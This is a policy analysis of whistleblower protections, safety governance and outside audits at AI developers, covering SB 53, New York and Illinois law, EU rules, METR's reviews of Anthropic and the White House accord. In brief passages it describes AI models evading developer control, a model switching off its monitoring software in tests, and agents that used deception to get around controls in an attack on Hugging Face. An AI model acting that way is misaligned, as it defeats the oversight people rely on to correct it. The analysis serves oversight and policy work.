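OpenAI's public whistleblowing policy bans retaliation, and the dismissals don't prove that the company broke it. None of the three researchers describes filing a report under the policy. They describe ordinary work with outside experts, which a policy on raising concerns may not cover. Much of the expertise on AI safety is outside the companies, so a researcher may need to discuss a worrying result with an outsider long before it becomes a formal complaint. The researchers ask OpenAI to set out how staff may do this.

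Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Companies often remove people quickly when they suspect a leak. But OpenAI dismissed three people at once without publicly explaining what they did wrong, so other employees have to guess what is still allowed.

The best argument for a chilling effect doesn't depend on who is right. Even if the researchers did leak a design, a colleague who doesn't know this may stop replying to METR as a precaution. OpenAI may have good legal reasons to keep personnel matters private, but it could explain the rule without discussing the researchers.

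The evidence that staff are actually afraid is weaker, because it comes mainly from three people who no longer work at OpenAI. They say they could disagree openly there before they were dismissed, which is rather different from Kokotajlo's description in 2024. The culture may have improved in between, or he and they may have worked in different parts of the company. They also mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. If only 40 signed a similar petition next year, that would be a better sign of fear than anything former employees can report, although people might also decline to sign because they disagreed with it.

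### Why silence says little

OpenAI features in most of these cases, which doesn't necessarily mean it has the worst culture in the industry. Outsiders hear from a critic only if something at the company worries an employee, the employee is willing to go public, and somebody passes the story on. A company with an open culture may give its staff fewer reasons to complain but more confidence to do so. A company that recruits people who worry about AI will also produce more public expressions of worry. Journalists also write far more about OpenAI than about Mistral.

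Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all companies have an open culture and half a fearful one. In a given year, an open company has a 30% chance of a serious safety problem, and if there is one, a 40% chance that an employee goes public. That makes a 12% chance of a public critic and an 88% chance of silence. A fearful company has a 60% chance of a serious problem but only a 25% chance that anyone goes public about it, which makes 15% and 85%. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after seeing the evidence, then says:

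P(open | silence) = (0.88 × 0.5) ÷ (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5) ≈ 51%

A year of silence has raised the outsider's estimate from 50% to 51%. Ten silent years would raise it to only 59%, if the culture stayed the same and each year were independent of the others.

The 25% is the most doubtful number, since nobody knows how many frightened people speak up anyway. Changing it gives:

| Chance that someone at a fearful company goes public about a serious problem | Chance the company is open, after a silent year | Chance the company is open, after a public critic |
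|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% | 80% |
| 25% | 51% | 44% |
| 50% | 56% | 29% |

Silence is weak evidence in every case. A critic speaking up can be much stronger evidence, but whether it reflects well or badly on the company depends on how effectively fear keeps people quiet. If fear silences nearly everyone, a critic is a sign that the company is open, whereas if it silences only half, a critic is a sign that something is wrong. Outsiders therefore can't rank companies by counting critics and have to look at what the critics say.

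### What makes an account stronger

Documents are most useful when they date from before the dispute, as Kokotajlo's exit agreement did, because nobody could have written them to win the argument. Balesni says he checked with his managers throughout his work with outside groups. If he did so in writing, those messages would be better evidence than later statements from either side.

Several witnesses also strengthen the evidence if they are independent. Suppose an outsider starts with a 50% chance that a company retaliated, and that an employee is three times as likely to complain if the company retaliated as if it didn't. (People dismissed for good reason complain too.) One complaint raises the chance to 75%. Three independent complaints raise it to 96%, because each one triples the odds. If the three people had agreed on a story beforehand, the chance would stay much closer to 75%.

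Korbak, Balesni and Wang wrote their letter together, so their shared claims about OpenAI's culture are weaker evidence than three separate accounts would be. But each gives separate evidence of what the company told them about their own dismissal. If current employees confirmed the account, as Hubinger and Marks did for Coxon, that would add more, because they would be risking their jobs and couldn't be motivated by resentment at being dismissed.

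A company's own change of policy may be the best confirmation outsiders can get. OpenAI could have dropped its exit terms only to end bad publicity, but dropping them still confirmed that they had existed. If it now publishes clear new rules on talking to outside researchers, that will suggest the old ones were less clear than it claimed. If the rules were already clear in September, it could publish that version instead, with its date.

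## What the law protects and what it makes companies disclose

OpenAI had a policy that banned retaliation when it dismissed the three researchers in October 2026. A company writes and interprets its own policy, so an employee with a serious warning also needs to know whether a court would protect her. In the United States, that depends on which state she works in and, in most states, on whether the danger she has seen is illegal.

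### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. California's general law bars employers in every industry from punishing an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes is a violation of the law, whether she tells a government agency or a manager. It protects, for example, an engineer who reports that her company is falsifying its accounts.

California's general whistleblower law may not protect an AI company employee who reports that a new model could help people break into hospital computers. Releasing such a model may be legal, so she may have a danger to report but no violation. The "Right to Warn" letter criticised this gap in 2024. LawAI, an organisation that researches law and AI, points out that the general law already applied to AI companies. A new law for their staff would therefore have been largely redundant unless it protected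 reports of dangers as well as violations of the law.

New York's rule used to be stricter still. In *Quirk v. Emergency Housing Group* (2003), an appeals court held that a whistleblower needed proof of an actual violation, so an employee who honestly misunderstood the law had no protection. Since 2022, the state has protected people who reasonably believe that their employer is breaking the law or putting the public in substantial and specific danger.

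### What staff may report under SB 53

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. They may report that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the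 following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

It isn't clear whom SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a court could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophes. An engineer who can't tell whether the law protects them may keep quiet.

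Covered employees may take their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) finds it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The list does not include journalists or outside research groups, so SB 53 would probably not have protected the conversations with METR and other safety organisations that Korbak and Balesni say led OpenAI to dismiss them.

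The threshold for a catastrophe is also hard to apply. Risks from AI are new and difficult to quantify, and LawAI worries that staff will stay silent because they can't tell whether a danger is big enough. A risk of killing 40 people would not qualify, and a risk of killing hundreds in separate incidents might not either.

The engineer whose model scored 65% on the hacking test would face a different limit, because she mainly worries that criminals will use the model to break into computers. An attack directed by a person has human oversight, so it falls outside the definition however much damage it does.

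SB 53 also helps her by requiring a large developer to comply with its own published framework. Her company's framework forbids releasing the model until the filter is stronger, so releasing it before then would break state law. Any employee, covered or not, could report that under the general whistleblower law.

This is probably SB 53's most important effect on whistleblowing, but it depends on how the company words its promises. If the framework had stated only that the company "may consider" a stronger filter, the engineer would have no violation to report. SaferAI gave firm promises higher marks than loose ones. In California, the wording now also affects what staff can safely report, which gives companies a reason to word their promises loosely.

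### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. A report made the week before a launch could therefore reach the board almost three months later.

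OpenAI's newer promise to update staff within 30 days is close to what SB 53 now requires for covered employees, so the promise is weaker evidence of goodwill than it would have been in 2025.

LawAI identifies several weaknesses in the channel. The company doesn't have to open it to everyone. If only 30 people can use it, managers may easily guess who wrote a report, and SB 53 doesn't forbid them from trying to find out. An employee may use the channel if she acts in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief. An employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her.

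The rules for court cases are better. The employee first has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, with "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons if she had reported nothing. If it can't, it loses the case. After a disputed dismissal, outsiders can seldom work out for themselves what the company would have done without the report.

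A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other staff. An employee who wins can recover her lawyers' fees. Luskin objects that SB 53 doesn't specify back pay or damages and still allows companies to send disputes to private arbitration, though LawAI expects that a successful employee could claim damages.

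California's labour commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is only 0.002% of $500 million in annual revenue. The same share of a $100,000 salary would be $2.

### What the September amendments removed

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local newsroom. Legislators replaced this with the narrower definition between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the bill passed. An expert group convened by the governor had recommended in June that the law protect all employees, contractors and third parties.

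Several groups that had supported the early draft were disappointed. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that whistleblowers would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much harm a risk would cause. The newsroom also compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect contractors and cover ordinary safety hazards.

The criticism is right about contractors and about ordinary staff who see a lawful danger, but it goes too far in two places. Employees don't have to prove that a catastrophe would happen, because SB 53 requires only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. The newsroom also reported that staff have no protection until harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe or report a violation. That confuses who is covered with what they may report. Most critical safety incidents do involve actual harm, but the law uses that term to define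 which jobs make someone a covered employee. Those employees can report a danger before anyone gets hurt.

The narrower text has defenders. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a group that sponsored the bill, told the newsroom that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly against companies, which also wanted to protect their trade secrets. LawAI sees an advantage in limiting reports of catastrophic risk to specialists, whose reports are likely to be better informed. An analysis for the California Legislature described the whole bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

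Protecting trade secrets is a fairly weak reason to limit whistleblower protection to certain jobs. SB 53 protects reports to authorities and to people inside the company, not leaks to the press, and the reports to authorities are exempt from public-records requests. The quality of reports is a better reason, because an attorney general with few AI experts could struggle with hundreds of vague warnings. But specialists aren't the only people who notice dangers, and contractors do much of the testing. To encourage good reports, a law could require reasonable grounds, as SB 53 already does, without also restricting protection by job title.

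### New York and Illinois

New York's law on frontier models is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Amendments that rewrote it became law on 27 March 2026, according to the legislation tracker LegiPlex (2026), and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of it follows SB 53 almost word for word, but it has no whistleblower section.

AI staff are nonetheless better protected in New York than in California, because New York's general whistleblower law already covers dangers that break no law. Staff do not have to estimate whether more than 50 people would be hurt. The law's text, the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, also counts former employees and individual contractors as employees.

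Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, becoming the third state to impose such duties on large AI developers and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The whistleblower section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies California's definition of a covered employee, the catastrophic threshold and the anonymous channel, but leaves out California's rules on the burden of proof, court orders and lawyers' fees.

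Most AI staff in Illinois would do better to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. It protects any employee who tells a government agency or a supervisor about a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public, as long as she believes in good faith that the danger exists. Illinois, like New York, therefore goes further than the states that protect only reports of illegal acts, though Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only exception.

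### The European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends the directive to breaches of the act itself, from 2 August 2026 under the act's original timetable. The directive covers anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. It also protects relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. This matters because LawAI notes that couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. In some circumstances the directive also protects people who go public, for instance if the authorities have failed to act on their report.

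The directive doesn't protect warnings about dangers that are entirely lawful. This matters less than it would in California, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. A company that ignores a serious danger may be breaking that rule.

In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, opened an online tool for reporting breaches. People can report anonymously and still exchange messages with officials, who can ask about technical details. For the first eight months, however, users could not count on the directive's protection for reports under the AI Act.

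### Proposals in Congress

No single federal law protects private-sector employees who warn of dangers from AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to change that. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, and the danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from forcing disputes over these protections into private arbitration.

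In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections. Grassley's original bill, the amendment and the draft were all still proposals in August 2026. Commentators disagree on whether Grassley's original bill covers contractors. Luskin says it does, while Sayidali and colleagues say the defence amendment added them.

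A federal law would matter most in California, where many leading developers are based and contractors have the least protection. The state laws may also be challenged in court. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state regulation of AI, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

### One contractor under five sets of rules

Suppose a large developer hires a contractor to test its models. The company starts letting an unreleased model run its research computers with little supervision. In the contractor's tests, the model sometimes switched off the software that monitors it. No specific rule forbids the deployment, and the company's framework is vague enough to allow it. The contractor thinks people could get hurt but doesn't know how many. She tells her manager, who does nothing. She then writes to the authorities, and the company ends her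 contract.

| Rules | Do they cover contractors? | Do they cover lawful dangers? | Is she protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | Only catastrophic risks, reported by covered employees | Probably not |
| New York | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Illinois | Only if they legally count as employees | Yes | Probably, if she works at the company's offices |
| European Union | Yes | No, but ignoring a systemic risk may be illegal | Perhaps |
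| Proposed federal amendment | Yes | Yes | Probably, if it becomes law |

In California, she could argue that she was really an employee. LawAI thinks this might work for someone with a full-time, long-term contract at one company. Even then, she would have to show that testing made her a covered employee, and that she had reasonable cause to believe the model could escape control and cause harm above the threshold. A permanent employee in sales who saw the same test results would be protected for reporting the danger only if she could point to a violation.

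Her case is simplest under New York law. She must reasonably believe that the danger is substantial and specific. She has already told her manager, which the state generally expects before a whistleblower goes to a public body.

In Illinois, her protection could depend on where she works. The state's general whistleblower law has excluded independent contractors since January 2025, as Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Broadens Scope of Whistleblower Act* explains. But according to Levin & Perconti, an Illinois law firm, a worker counts as an employee unless she meets three conditions: she is free of the company's control, she has an independent trade of her own, and her work is either outside the company's usual business or away from its premises. Testing models is a normal part of an AI developer's business, so a tester who works in its offices fails the last condition and gets an employee's protection.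 If she works from home, she meets that condition, and the result depends on the other two.

In the EU, she would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company was breaking the AI Act. She could argue that it had failed to manage the risk of losing control of the model. The company might answer that it had assessed the risk and accepted it, or that the Act did not apply because it never meant to sell this model in Europe.

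SB 53 can protect the job of a covered employee who follows its rules, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on her warning or stop the deployment. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change course.

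### What companies must publish about governance

California law requires some of what SaferAI scores. A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it tests for dangerous abilities and how it reviews the results before a release. Only one of the ten is about governance in general: "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

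A company can meet that requirement without having a risk officer, a board risk committee or internal auditors, and it may not have to disclose who can stop a launch. New York requires slightly more, because the framework there must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. How much this adds will depend on the office that enforces the act. Illinois uses California's wording, but companies there don't have to publish a framework until 1 January 2028.

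The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is much more specific. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta declined in 2025. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the code, divides responsibility for systemic risk into oversight, ownership, support and assurance. It also commits the company to providing enough resources and promoting a healthy risk culture.

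The code describes one way to meet the duty on responsibility, which closely resembles the three lines model with a board committee above it. Whoever supports and monitors the work, such as a chief risk officer, must not also run research or product development. The code's signs of a healthy risk culture include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use, yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy, and no retaliation against workers who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities.

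Outsiders most want to know about these features, but companies can meet the duty on culture without them, and they report mainly to the AI Office. METR's template provides for publishing summaries of the framework and of reports on models only "as necessary". A company could run an excellent staff survey under the code and never publish the results.

### What outsiders learn and what stays confidential

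California's rules divide the information like this:

| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| The framework, and the reason for any major change within 30 days | The public |
| Summaries of risk assessments for each new model, with results | The public |
| Summaries of risks from models the company uses internally | The Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services, with anonymised totals published from 2027 |
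| Covered employees' reports to the attorney general | The attorney general, with anonymised totals published from 2027 |
| Covered employees' reports through the company's anonymous channel | The company, including its officers and directors |

The public part is useful because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company of this size, but a lawsuit by the attorney general would be embarrassing and could expose internal documents. Outsiders therefore have somewhat more reason to believe a company's framework than they did before 2026. Companies may black out passages to protect trade secrets or security if they describe what they removed and why.

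Outsiders can't always tell which companies the rules apply to, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, though other companies have probably qualified since then with newer models. Starting in 2027, Illinois will publish a list of the large developers that have registered with the state.

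Readers will learn little about any one company from the yearly totals. If California's attorney general announces ten reports from covered employees, a reader won't know whether they came from ten companies or one. A total of zero would be even harder to interpret than a hotline that receives no reports, since it could also mean that staff did not think they were covered.

The incident totals will also leave out a lot because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. No one has reported that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents injured people or caused a billion dollars in damage. If it did neither, OpenAI would have had to report it to California only if it met three conditions, each of which lawyers could dispute: the agents used deception against the company to get around its controls, they did so outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception showed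 a materially greater catastrophic risk.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. The report argues that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen the system of outside testing.

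For now, the public learns least about models that a company uses only internally, like the one in the contractor's case. The company doesn't have to publish a report on such a model, and the summaries it sends to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from public-records requests. Only staff, contractors and any outsiders the company gives access to can compare those summaries with what the model did.

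## Assessments by outsiders with inside access

AI companies now give a few outsiders inside access. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let staff from METR, the research group that helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, work in its offices and use its internal tools. Such access could settle questions that published documents leave open, but only if the assessor asks for the right evidence. So far, companies have given it mainly to people who study models.

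### What an assessor would need

To judge a risk officer's power or a company's culture, an assessor would need roughly this:

| Evidence | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Records of release decisions, including test logs, drafts and minutes | Who decided, and what did they know at the time? |
| The risk officer's written objections and what happened after each | Does the officer ever change a decision? |
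| Confidential interviews with staff the assessor chooses | Do people hold back bad news, and why? |
| A survey of all staff, with the response rate | How common is the fear? |
| Anonymised counts of internal reports and their outcomes | What happens to a warning, and to the person who gave it? |
| The right to publish unfavourable findings | Will anyone outside hear the answers? |

Overruled objections are the most direct evidence of a risk officer's power, but they are easy to misread. Suppose company A delayed eight of the ten launches its risk officer objected to, and company B delayed both of the launches its officer objected to. B's officer was never overruled, but she might object only when she knows the chief executive already agrees with her. To find out, the assessor has to start from the test results and look for launches that somebody should have questioned. In the case of the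 engineer whose model scored 65% on the hacking test, that means finding the late run in the raw logs and tracing how far up the company it was reported.

Who picks the evidence also matters. Suppose a company does 200 test runs in a year and managers leave ten bad ones out of their summaries. An assessor who compares 30 randomly chosen runs with the summaries has an 81% chance of catching at least one omission. If the company picks the 30, the chance may be zero. Random choice works badly for interviews, though. If three people in a company of 4,000 know about a suppressed result, 15 random interviews have about a 1% chance of reaching any of them. The assessor can instead use the logs to find out who ran each test and interview those people.

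Interviews can uncover fear but can't show how widespread it is, which was the weakness of the Boeing panel's review, so the assessor also needs the survey. Counts of reports are much more useful when the assessor can see what happened to the people who made them. If 20% of those people left within a year, compared with 8% of their teammates, the assessor would have reason to read the personnel files of those who left. The difference wouldn't prove retaliation, because unhappy people are more likely both to complain and to leave.

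### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. Its work at Anthropic has since moved much closer to an audit, although it specifically checks the company's claims about risk.

The first of these checks was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts, and used existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. A review of governance would use much the same evidence. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

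METR (2026) did a similar review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy, and thought the evidence was generally clearly presented. METR (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of using AI to automate AI research, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how staff used the company's models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. A survey about whether staff are afraid to speak up could have the same flaws, so an assessor needs the questionnaire as well as the results.

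METR's longest visit was for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

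METR also reviewed one section of the company's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

These reviews cover what the models might do and how fast research is moving. None was designed to examine governance, and their conclusions don't show whether anyone at Anthropic could stop a launch.

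The August review nonetheless came close to addressing a governance question, because METR could compare the public report with a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

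The two versions differ only slightly, and Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best guess. But the public version omitted the doubt expressed in the private one, and a bad test result can disappear in the same way before it reaches the board. An assessor of governance would next ask who chose the public wording and whether anyone objected to it.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's assessment that was not already public. METR could disclose that the company had used this right and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR was able to share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the aim was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

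These terms are better than a plain confidentiality agreement, because readers at least know how much they are missing. But readers still have to trust METR's conclusion, because they can't check the redacted evidence. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

The company's stated reason would justify far fewer redactions in a review of governance. Learning that a risk officer objected to a launch and that the chief executive overruled her wouldn't help a competitor train a better model. Some records would include technical details, which the company could black out, and others would identify employees. The rest would mostly be embarrassing rather than commercially useful. An assessor could therefore ask for narrower redaction rights when reviewing who decided what, and the company would need a different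 reason to refuse.

METR has been willing to publish criticism, and Anthropic has kept giving it access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". The team has six members, who use company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's continued access is decent evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism from outsiders. It is weaker evidence about the industry, because the companies most willing to give outsiders access are probably those that expect a reasonably favorable assessment.

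In its May 2025 framework, Anthropic promised a yearly outside review that would cover governance, but only by checking whether staff had followed procedure, not whether they had made good decisions. METR, by contrast, challenges the company's conclusions in its reviews but does not set out to trace who reached them. A full assessment would need both kinds of review.

### The White House accord

Outside assessment became a promise of the wider industry on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control in the two-page text:

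- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

This is close to the three lines model with outside auditors added. The board committee would be new for some companies. Anthropic, for example, had no risk committee in the framework that SaferAI scored. But none of the four layers concerns whistleblowers or culture, and the external auditor examines the controls. Depending on how broadly the auditor interprets "controls", the audit could cover who has the power to override them or be limited to testing a filter.

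The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed some with the White House's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
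| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have the internal standards that the auditors would presumably check. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. On 1 January, outsiders will be able to check whether each company has announced an auditor, but it will be much harder to find out whether the auditor has seen anything important.

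The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the December meeting "adds heft" to the accord. That seems fair, because a missed deadline would at least be visible. Companies made a vaguer version of the promise to an earlier White House in 2023. Those commitments also called for outside oversight but, as O'Brien and Miller pointed out, didn't specify who would do the auditing.

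The accord leaves the same gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might bring in six specialists for eleven weeks, while another might hire the firm that designed its controls to spend two weeks confirming that they exist. The objection is correct, though Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them.

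### Proposals for stronger assessments

One remedy is to label audits by how demanding they are, as Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Their four "AI Assurance Levels" run from time-limited audits to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. METR's 2025 review would rank well below the top level, given METR's admission about gaming. If the companies that signed the accord had to publish the level of each audit, readers could distinguish the audit by six specialists from the two-week visit.

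Some legislators want to stop AI companies from choosing their own assessors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations instead. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, by which time a developer could have released several new models.

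*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Illinois already has a law requiring yearly independent audits, and that California's proposals of November 2026 include independent monitors at AI companies. A monitor who works in the building every day would hear a good deal about how the company treats the people who test its models, which an evaluator hired to test models won't necessarily look at. Legislators could ask monitors to report on this treatment.

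### Who pays the assessor

An assessor has a reason to please the company that pays it. Financial audit has had this problem for a century and has never fully solved it. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned more from Enron for consulting and other services than for the audit, and approved accounts that were badly misleading. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, banned auditors from selling many other services to the same client, and set up a public body to inspect auditors' work. Companies still pay for their audits, but the managers under scrutiny no longer control the contract. The accord's board committees could hire assessors for AI companies in the same way.

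Experimental evidence also suggests that the method of payment matters. Factories in Gujarat, India, normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the legal limit. The six companies could pay into a similar fund, though pollution is much easier to recheck than a risk officer's influence.

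METR avoids the problem by taking no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. It can afford this because it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Money is not the main constraint on such assessments. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks comes to about 28 person-weeks. Doing the same at all six companies twice a year would take about seven full-time staff, which donors could easily pay for.

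Anthropic writes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But even unpaid evaluators depend on the company for access, which they could lose by offending it. A fixed term of access would help, as would a promise to publish the reason if the company ends the arrangement early.

### Secrets and security

The American nuclear industry's confidential assessments offer a partial answer to companies' objection that assessors could leak their secrets. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, watch people work, interview them and grade the plant. Keeping the reports confidential encourages candour, but the grades still have consequences because chief executives see how their plants compare with others and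 insurers take the grades into account.

Some of this would transfer well to AI companies. Watching a launch meeting would reveal more about a risk officer than reading the minutes, and experienced people from another developer would know which questions to ask. But American utilities had little reason to fear that visitors from another plant would steal their customers. AI developers compete with one another, so the assessors would probably have to come from outside the industry. Confidential grades help the public only if someone else can act on them. Nuclear plants have a regulator that can shut them down, but no American regulator has comparable powers over AI companies.

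Every assessor adds a security risk by giving thieves another way in. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Having assessors work on the company's own machines reduces the risk. A review of governance also needs less risky material, since finding out who overruled whom doesn't require copying a model's files.

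Confidentiality can also stop staff from talking to the assessor. Koch and two co-authors recall that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea" in September 2026. Within weeks OpenAI had dismissed METR's contact at the company. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, employees elsewhere will want written permission before they answer an assessor's questions. Anthropic gave its staff such permission for METR's investigation of the company's four incidents, and every company that hires an auditor under the accord could do the same.

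### Audits that turn into checklists

An auditor with a fixed list can confirm that a company has a risk officer, a hotline and a committee, but outsiders can often learn this from the company's website. Desai's remedies are mostly about candour: assessors should disclose their business ties, explain their methods and state what they left out, and someone independent should review their work. Readers who knew that an audit had excluded release decisions would at least not think it had assessed them.

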